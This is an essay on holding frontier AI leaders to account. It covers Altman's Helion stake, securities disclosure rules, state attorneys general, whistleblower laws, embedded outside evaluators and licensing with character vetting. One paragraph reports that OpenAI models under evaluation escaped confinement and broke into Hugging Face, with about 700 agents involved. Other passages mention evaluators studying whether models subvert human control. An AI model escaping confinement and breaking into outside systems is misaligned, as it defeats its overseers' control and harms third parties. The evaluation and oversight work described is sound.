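### A conflict of interest worked through: Helion

A leader can disclose every investment he owns and still have a reason to steer his company's business toward them. Altman holds no direct equity in OpenAI, but a document shown at the Musk trial listed his holdings in nine companies that had done business with it, according to Reuters' *OpenAI chief Altman has over $2 billion stake in companies* (2026). Some of the stakes are too small to matter much, such as his $3.2 million share of Cerebras, a chip maker that has a $10 billion computing deal with OpenAI. The largest was in Helion Energy, a company with no revenue that is trying to build the first fusion power plant.

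Altman put $375 million into Helion in 2021 and chaired its board until March 2026. GeekWire reported that he testified to owning roughly a third of the company, a stake valued at about $1.65 billion in late 2025. Berber Jin and Kate Clark of The Wall Street Journal reported in *Sam Altman's Side Hustles Blur the Line* (2026) that he had asked OpenAI to lead a funding round for Helion when it was running short of cash. Under the proposal, OpenAI would have invested about $500 million at a valuation of roughly $35 billion, up from $5.4 billion in January 2025. Altman's stake would then have been worth about $10.5 billion, a paper gain of nearly $9 billion, or about 18 times OpenAI's investment. Because he owns almost none of OpenAI, he would have borne almost none of the loss if the investment failed.

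OpenAI refused, but it took rights to buy up to 50 gigawatts of Helion's electricity by 2035, which Helion used to attract other investors, according to a summary of the Journal's reporting in Shopifreaks' *A WSJ report finds Sam Altman sought OpenAI investment in companies* (2026). Helion expects about 50 megawatts from each reactor, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI is in talks to buy fusion energy from Helion*, so 50 gigawatts would take around a thousand reactors. In June 2026 Helion raised $465 million at a valuation of $15.5 billion in a round led by Thrive (Helion, 2026), the firm that had suspended the OpenAI share purchase in 2023. If Altman kept all his shares, they were then worth about $4.6 billion. Nobody outside the deal can say how much of the increase in value came from OpenAI's name, since Helion had also reported technical progress. The US government has since made plans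 to invest $175 million, according to Stenlund (2026) in *USA går in med miljarder i Sam Altmans kärnfusionsbolag*.

Altman testified that he was "recused from it on both sides" when OpenAI and Helion made their first agreement, in 2024, and that he did not sign it. Asked what recusal meant in practice, he said it covered "the decision to proceed and the final approval of terms". He also testified that in late 2022 he had asked OpenAI's board to explore working with Helion and had vouched for the deal. How serious his involvement was depends on which rules apply.

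| What the executive might do | OpenAI's practice, as Altman described it | Delaware law, section 144 | Federal officials, 18 U.S.C. 208 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Propose the deal or argue for it | Allowed | Allowed | Forbidden |
| Vote on it | Forbidden | Allowed, but only disinterested directors' votes protect the deal | Forbidden |
| Keep the stake | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed only if he stays out of the matter entirely |
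| Keep the stake from the public | Allowed | Allowed | Senior officials must disclose it under a separate law |

OpenAI has not disclosed the details of its policy, so the first column is based on Altman's testimony. The company's *Raising Concerns Policy* lists self-dealing and undisclosed relationships as misconduct that staff should report, but employees can't tell from this whether a disclosed proposal from the chief executive is acceptable. The Journal reported that some employees avoided an internal chat channel about the Helion investment because they feared their words would end up in court.

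Delaware amended section 144 in March 2025 to give firmer protection to deals in which a director or officer has an interest. A court can't unwind such a deal or award damages because of that interest if disinterested directors knew the material facts and approved the deal in good faith and without gross negligence. The deal is also protected if disinterested shareholders approve it or its terms are shown to be fair. The Helion power agreement of March 2026 would qualify if Altman's colleagues knew about his stake, which they plainly did, and understood the terms. Under this rule, it doesn't matter that he had promoted Helion to them.

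Section 208, the criminal law described earlier, doesn't apply to private executives, so Altman's conduct can't violate it. For an official, though, recommending a deal counts as taking part in it, so proposing the $500 million investment without a waiver would have been an offense. A waiver would be hard to justify for a stake of that size. Recusal would also be awkward, because Altman said "a huge percentage" of his time at OpenAI goes into securing energy and computing power. A government ethics officer would probably tell an official in that position to sell the stake.

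A ban that strict makes a chief executive less useful to the company, because he may not speak about energy or any of the hundreds of startups he has backed. Altman took part when OpenAI negotiated a $200 million data deal with Reddit, in which he held a large stake, because, he said, the board wanted the person who knew most about it. He had others in the room and left approval of the final terms to the board. But recusal from the final vote does not limit a chief executive's influence over matters the board never votes on. Jin and Clark reported, citing a person familiar with the talks, that Altman asked the Japanese investor SoftBank to put money into Helion while SoftBank was negotiating a $40 billion investment in OpenAI. OpenAI was not a party to the Helion financing, so its directors had nothing to approve.

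Taylor testified on May 11, 2026 that Altman had been "forthright" and "proactive and transparent" about his ties to other companies, according to PYMNTS's *Sam Altman's Investments Face Scrutiny From Oversight Committee*. Some of the directors who fired Altman had said they knew too little about his investments to judge his deals. If Taylor is right, that problem has eased, though disclosure does not remove Altman's incentive to favor companies he has invested in. The refusal to invest in Helion is the best evidence that the new board can say no to him.

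Politicians have pursued the matter with little visible result. In a letter dated May 8, the House Oversight Committee (2026) asked OpenAI for a briefing from a legal officer and for documents on its audit committee and conflict policies going back to 2015, all by May 22. The committee does not appear to have published any findings since. On May 12, Republican attorneys general asked the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US markets regulator, to scrutinize OpenAI's filings. The Decoder's *Sam Altman's personal investments face political scrutiny* counted six attorneys general, but the West Virginia Attorney General's *Attorney General McCuskey, coalition of AGs urge SEC to review OpenAI* lists ten states. Bloomberg Law's *State Legal Leaders Seek SEC Probe of OpenAI's Public Offering* (2026) reported that they accused Altman of "a history of self-dealing" and warned that state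 pension funds would be "forced buyers" of OpenAI shares through index funds. Altman denies self-dealing, and the SEC declined to comment.

### What a stock listing adds

The attorneys general had written because OpenAI was preparing to sell shares to the public. It filed confidentially in June 2026 (Condon, *OpenAI hit with multistate probe into possible user harm*, 2026). Later that month, Dina's *OpenAI may delay its IPO to 2027 to chase $1tn* (2026) described Altman as holding out for a higher valuation. Altman gave a different reason in September, when he ruled out a 2026 listing and called it an "ill-advised moment" given the safety work ahead (Ma, *Sam Altman confirms OpenAI won't go public this year*, 2026). Anthropic did go public. It priced its shares at $83 in November, for a valuation of $1.5 trillion (AP, *Anthropic prices its IPO at $83 per share*, 2026), and raised a record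 $81.3 billion (CBS News, *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*, 2026).

Anthropic therefore now works under disclosure rules that OpenAI has so far avoided. A listed American company must report any transaction above $120,000 in which a director, an executive or a close relative has a material interest, and must describe how it reviews such transactions. If OpenAI went public, it would almost certainly have to publish the Helion agreement, Altman's interest in it and the outline of the conflict policy. Boards of listed companies also typically prevent such conflicts by barring top executives from large outside stakes and paying them in the company's own shares. Altman has come to regret having no equity in OpenAI, which he called a "big trust-destroying thing" in an interview covered in Dina's *Sam Altman says OpenAI will put its mission before its share price*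 (2026).

The chief executive and chief financial officer of a listed company must personally certify its regular reports, and knowingly certifying a false one is a crime. Investors can sue over material misstatements in the offering documents without proving intent, but directors have a defense if they can show that they investigated with reasonable care. If someone has committed securities fraud and their conduct shows unfitness, the SEC can ask a court to bar them from serving as an officer or director of any public company. This is the closest American corporate law comes to an integrity standard with a penalty. The SEC sought such a bar against Elon Musk in 2018 over his tweet that he had secured funding to take Tesla private. He settled within days without admitting wrongdoing, paid $20 million and gave up the chairmanship for three years, but remained chief executive.

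These rules protect investors. A company must disclose what a reasonable shareholder would consider important, which includes a safety failure likely to cost it money but not necessarily one whose damage would fall on others. The SEC reviews whether the disclosure is adequate, but doesn't assess whether executives are fit for the job before they take it. The executives who certify a listed company's reports are also not always the ones in charge of its AI. Alphabet owns Google DeepMind, for example, but Alphabet's chief executive and finance chief sign the certifications. If an executive misled the directors about a safety review but investors were told nothing false, securities law would usually offer no remedy.

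## Choosing an outside enforcer: attorneys general, whistleblowers, evaluators or a licensing body

State attorneys general, employees and outside evaluators each cover some of what securities law doesn't. A licensing body could cover more, but none exists for AI.

| Enforcer | What sets it in motion | What it can see | Penalty | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| State attorney general | A charity's restructuring, a complaint, a suspected breach of law | Records it requests or subpoenas | Lawsuits, fines, removal of a charity's directors by a court | Relies on OpenAI's own board to apply the 2025 terms |
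| Employee | One person's decision to speak | What that person meets at work | None directly, though a report can start an investigation | Fear of losing pay or a career |
| Resident evaluator | The company's invitation | What the company agrees to open | Bad publicity | The company can redact evidence or end the arrangement |
| Licensing body | An application or renewal | Finances, personal history, references | Loss of the post | Officials can turn it on their opponents |

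### Attorneys general

A charity has no shareholders to sue its directors, so state attorneys general act for the people it is meant to serve. For OpenAI, those people are "all of humanity", according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). California also has authority because the nonprofit operates and holds assets there. Both states therefore had leverage when OpenAI proposed in 2024 to release its business from the nonprofit's control.

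Not For Private Gain, a coalition of legal and AI policy advocates, asked both attorneys general in April 2025 to stop the plan. Its central argument was that the attorneys general could hold the nonprofit to its mission, which OpenAI's existing operating agreement put ahead of profit. In an ordinary public benefit corporation, enforcement would fall to shareholders instead. *What OpenAI Told California's Attorney General* (Lovely, 2025) notes that legal scholars could not find a case in which a Delaware court held such a company liable for neglecting its purpose.

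In May 2025 OpenAI agreed to leave the nonprofit in control but still wanted the new corporate form. In *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025), its lawyers answered a separate petition from California nonprofits and labor leaders, complaining of "serious misconceptions." Lovely reported that they also wrote that many potential investors had declined to invest because of the unusual structure.

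The attorneys general let OpenAI's conversion proceed in October 2025 under several conditions. OpenAI agreed that only the mission would count in safety decisions, and that a safety committee of the nonprofit's board could halt a model's release even if the company's own risk thresholds allowed it. The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, may attend meetings of the company's board but may not be a member. OpenAI must also report publicly on its mission every year, make senior staff available to California officials each quarter, and give 21 days' notice before the nonprofit consents to a change of control.

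These terms barely cover a leader's personal conduct. The agreement with the California Attorney General calls for "robust" conflict-of-interest policies without specifying what they must forbid, and it lets the company's board decide which directors are independent. It contains no test of an executive's honesty. California made its consent conditional on OpenAI having supplied accurate information and omitted no material facts, so the attorney general could reopen the matter if someone at OpenAI misled the state. However, that condition applies to the organization, not the person responsible.

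Charity law can go further. New York's attorney general, Letitia James, sued the National Rifle Association and its leader, Wayne LaPierre, in 2020. In 2024 a jury found LaPierre liable for misusing the group's money, and a judge barred him from paid work there for ten years. Altman sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board, so he also owes duties to a charity, although a case against him would need evidence that he had breached them. The NRA called the suit political, and James had called the group a "terrorist organization" while running for office. Most state attorneys general are elected, so any standard they enforce carries a risk of political enforcement.

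The 2025 terms were seriously tested within a year. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that models it was evaluating had escaped confinement and broken into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. About 700 software agents took part, and OpenAI took a week to realize the agents were its own. In a September review, Not For Private Gain (2026) could not establish whether anyone had told Kolter's committee about earlier escapes. The coalition found no public sign that the committee had its own staff, and OpenAI had not yet named a second director to serve only on the nonprofit's board, a step due by late October. Kolter had testified in May that his committee had formally requested delays to two models and met no resistance. Much of the coalition's criticism concerns information that OpenAI hasn't published, which may or may not show a breach of the terms.

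A wider group of states is now investigating OpenAI. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Probed by Coalition of State Attorneys General* (2026) reported in June that the states had requested information on many topics and that the company was cooperating. Other coverage said the investigation concerned possible harm to users. Investigators might find evidence of what executives knew, but nothing public suggests that they are examining anyone's fitness to lead. Attorneys general's powers over charities don't apply to Anthropic or Google DeepMind, because no charity controls either company.

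### Employees

Employees are more likely than any official to notice that a leader's account is false, but OpenAI gave departing staff a strong reason to keep quiet. In May 2024 Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that the company had asked them to sign an indefinite non-disparagement agreement, which barred them from criticizing it. Those who refused risked losing equity they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher, refused, risking a stake worth about $1.7 million.

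Altman wrote that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity and never would. He called the provision embarrassing and said he "did not know this was happening" but should have. Piper then published company documents from April 2023 that gave OpenAI broad power to cancel equity and bore Altman's signature. The signature proves that he approved the documents, but chief executives sign many papers that lawyers prepare, and he may not have read the clause or known how managers were using it. Even by his own account, he was unaware of a policy that kept criticism from the board and the public. OpenAI dropped the policy and released most former employees from their agreements.

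The following month, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They asked frontier AI companies to accept four principles:

- Companies should not ban criticism about risks or punish it by withholding money already earned.
- They should offer an anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and an independent expert body.
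- They should let staff discuss risks openly, as long as trade secrets stay protected.
- They should not retaliate against people who disclose confidential information about risks after other channels have failed.

Companies resist the last principle most, because an employee may misjudge both how serious the risk is and how sensitive the confidential information is. OpenAI replied that it agreed rigorous debate was needed and that it already had an anonymous hotline.

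California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, bars developers of the largest models from punishing or silencing certain employees who report a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a violation of the act. "Catastrophic" means, roughly, more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The protection covers reports to the state attorney general, federal authorities or people inside the company with power to act. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also run an anonymous reporting channel and pass its reports to officers and directors every quarter, excluding any officer or director accused in a report.

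SB 53's whistleblower protections cover only employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer on another team must rely on an older California law that protects reports of illegal conduct. SB 53 also forbids developers to make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except for reasonable statements made in good faith, and sets fines of up to $1 million per violation. Because this rule applies to the company, a chief executive who falsely told his directors that a safety review had taken place would probably fall outside it, and an employee who reported him might not qualify for protection.

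The federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which Senator Chuck Grassley and colleagues from both parties introduced in May 2025, would cover far more people, including contractors and former employees. It would protect reports of violations of federal law, and also reports of security lapses and failures to respond to a substantial and specific danger, even where no law forbids them. Employees could seek reinstatement and double back pay, and no contract could waive these rights. The bill does not appear to have become law. New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, regulates large developers but has no whistleblower section, partly because New York already protects workers who report serious dangers to public safety. The European Union's general whistleblower directive has covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2026.

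### Resident evaluators

An outside evaluator working inside the company can check a leader's statements without relying on an employee to risk their career. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised outside evaluators lasting access similar to that of employees, and Altman soon made a similar pledge. In October Anthropic admitted a team from METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, according to the company's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026).

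Six METR staff received equipment, desks and about the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk teams, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic cannot veto their findings, but it can require redactions within set categories and decides what belongs in each. The categories include customer data, model architecture and privileged legal material (Sizov, *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників*, 2026). METR may state publicly whether it considers a redaction justified. The legal category matters for candor because it could cover a dispute like the one over GPT-4 Turbo, which depended on what OpenAI's lawyers had told Altman.

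METR has already found a gap between what Anthropic wrote privately and what it told the public. In its August risk report, the company acknowledged that AI had sped up its research considerably, though by less than a factor of two. According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), the confidential version gave a central estimate just under two and treated it as more likely too high than too low, but added that exceeding two was plausible. METR calculated a speedup of 1.97 from one of the company's indicators. Anthropic's public statement matched its best estimate but would have left readers less concerned than the company's own analysts were. In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the evaluators agreed that catastrophic risk from the models was low but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's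 early-warning threshold, a view they reached without having to judge anyone's character.

The public still has to take much of this on trust. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR's team was equivalent to two and a half full-time people working for eleven weeks, and it conducted about fifteen interviews. METR took no payment beyond free use of Anthropic's models.

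Gyges (2026) argued in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not. METR acknowledges that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it works in a building that hosts some of them. Gyges argued that an accountant with such ties would probably have to withdraw from an audit, and that Anthropic can revoke whatever authority METR has. The second objection is hard to answer while METR's access depends on an invitation, but METR's record on independence is better than the critique implies. In May 2026, METR (2026) publicly concluded that an Anthropic risk report did not adequately support its conclusion. In a later review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) disclosed that Anthropic could have vetoed the review but redacted nothing.

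OpenAI's version, announced in November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, is narrower. It involves METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six working for four months on whether models try to subvert human control. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes six weeks on site. Apollo must involve OpenAI before talking substantively with any employee it hasn't approved in advance, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that no assessor can read OpenAI's internal messages. OpenAI answered that no standards for such work exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to more people, and that it expects to deepen the relationships.

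Apollo's publication terms show how a company can limit scrutiny without having a veto over publication. OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavorable. Apollo can't publish what an employee tells it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, but Apollo may disclose that OpenAI declined to confirm it. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quoted these terms in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026). He welcomed the program but judged that it falls short of Altman's September pledge. If later phases don't widen the access, that pledge will be evidence of how far to rely on Altman's public commitments.

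All these evaluators study models, training and monitoring. They reduce the need to take a leader's word on those subjects, but they don't examine his investments or hear what he tells directors. They also can't stop a release. In *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026), Apollo Research warned that embedded evaluation may not achieve much if companies give its findings little weight in their decisions. Anthropic aims to propose by December 15 how governments could support evaluators' funding, access and independence, which might address the complaint that a company can dismiss its evaluators at will.

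### Licensing with personal vetting

No regulator has examined an AI executive's fitness for a license, but Altman once entered a comparable process. Farrow and Marantz reported in The New Yorker that he sought a US security clearance but withdrew, and that people involved in the process worried about his financial dealings with foreign governments. His withdrawal is not a finding against him. Raising money abroad was part of his job, and he may have withdrawn for unrelated reasons, such as the time a long application takes.

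Applicants for a security clearance list their foreign contacts, finances, criminal record and drug use, and investigators interview people who know them. Officials then apply thirteen published guidelines, one of which covers dishonesty and lack of candor, and resolve doubts against the applicant. This process covers the matters that OpenAI's directors struggled to establish. But Altman could leave the clearance process and remain chief executive, because his post did not depend on the result. A license would have to make the post conditional on passing, as the NRC's powers over reactor staff do.

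Defense contracting is a closer precedent, since a company that handles classified work must have a senior manager with a clearance. But it can place the work in a subsidiary with its own cleared head and formally deny the parent company's executives access to the classified information. An AI licensing law would need to prevent the same maneuver by naming the people who actually control the training and release of models.

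The main objection is that officials can use a character test to punish someone for his opinions. J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had led the laboratory that built the first atomic bombs, advised against a crash program to build the hydrogen bomb. In 1954 the Atomic Energy Commission held a closed hearing on his security clearance. The hearing board found him loyal but voted two to one against him, partly because of his conduct over the hydrogen bomb. The commissioners then voted four to one to end his access, citing "fundamental defects" in his character. Their chairman, Lewis Strauss, was a personal enemy who had received FBI reports on Oppenheimer's conversations with his lawyers. In 2022, 55 years after Oppenheimer's death, the energy secretary, Jennifer Granholm, vacated the decision because the commission had broken its own rules.

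The case also raised a real question of candor, because Oppenheimer admitted that he had lied to security officers in 1943 about an approach on behalf of the Soviet Union. A fair tribunal might have kept him on despite that lie, or removed him for it alone. The commission mixed it with his politics, friendships and technical advice, so nobody could tell which had decided the matter.

Supporters of vetting can reply that the rules should be narrow enough to prevent this. A statute could require leaders to disclose large outside stakes, stay out of decisions that affect those stakes, and make no knowingly false statement about safety to directors or regulators. To remove an executive, an official would have to identify the statement or stake, show the evidence and give written reasons, and the executive could appeal to a court. Such rules make it harder to punish an opinion, but they don't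 stop a hostile government from choosing whom to investigate. Appeal rights also help only if officials respect them. In March 2025 President Trump revoked the security clearances of a list of political opponents by memorandum, without a hearing.

### Character or competition

People who worry about AI's dangers disagree about whether to focus on leaders' character. Kokotajlo said he left OpenAI because he had lost trust in its leaders to handle artificial general intelligence responsibly. On this view, the chief executive matters a great deal because he decides which warnings are passed up, who runs safety work and when a model is ready. The evaluator programs offer some support for this view, since Anthropic and OpenAI face much the same competition, yet one opened far more of its internal systems to evaluators than the other.

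Others think competition would compromise any leader. Toner and McCauley criticized Altman, but they also concluded in The Economist that self-governance cannot reliably withstand the pressure of profit. Critics now cite Anthropic as their example, because people who had left OpenAI founded it to be more careful. In 2023 Anthropic promised to pause training if its safety measures fell behind its models. In February 2026 it dropped the commitment to pause unilaterally. On November 18 a statement organized by the Center for AI Safety called Anthropic "not a safe AI company" and accused it of warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it first. More than 1,000 people had signed within a week, The Next Web and the organizers reported. The signers ranged from safety researchers to people who want faster development, so they hardly agree on what is wrong.

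Anthropic had defended the February change by arguing that a pause by careful developers could let the least careful ones set the pace. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told Time that unilateral commitments made little sense while competitors were racing ahead. In September Amodei called on the whole industry to slow down and committed Anthropic to admitting evaluators whether or not others followed.

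A company can make that defense with complete honesty, but in doing so it concedes much of what the critics say about competition. An integrity standard could penalize a leader who secretly broke a promise to pause. But Anthropic announced that it was changing its promise, and only a rule that also bound its competitors would have addressed its reason for the change.
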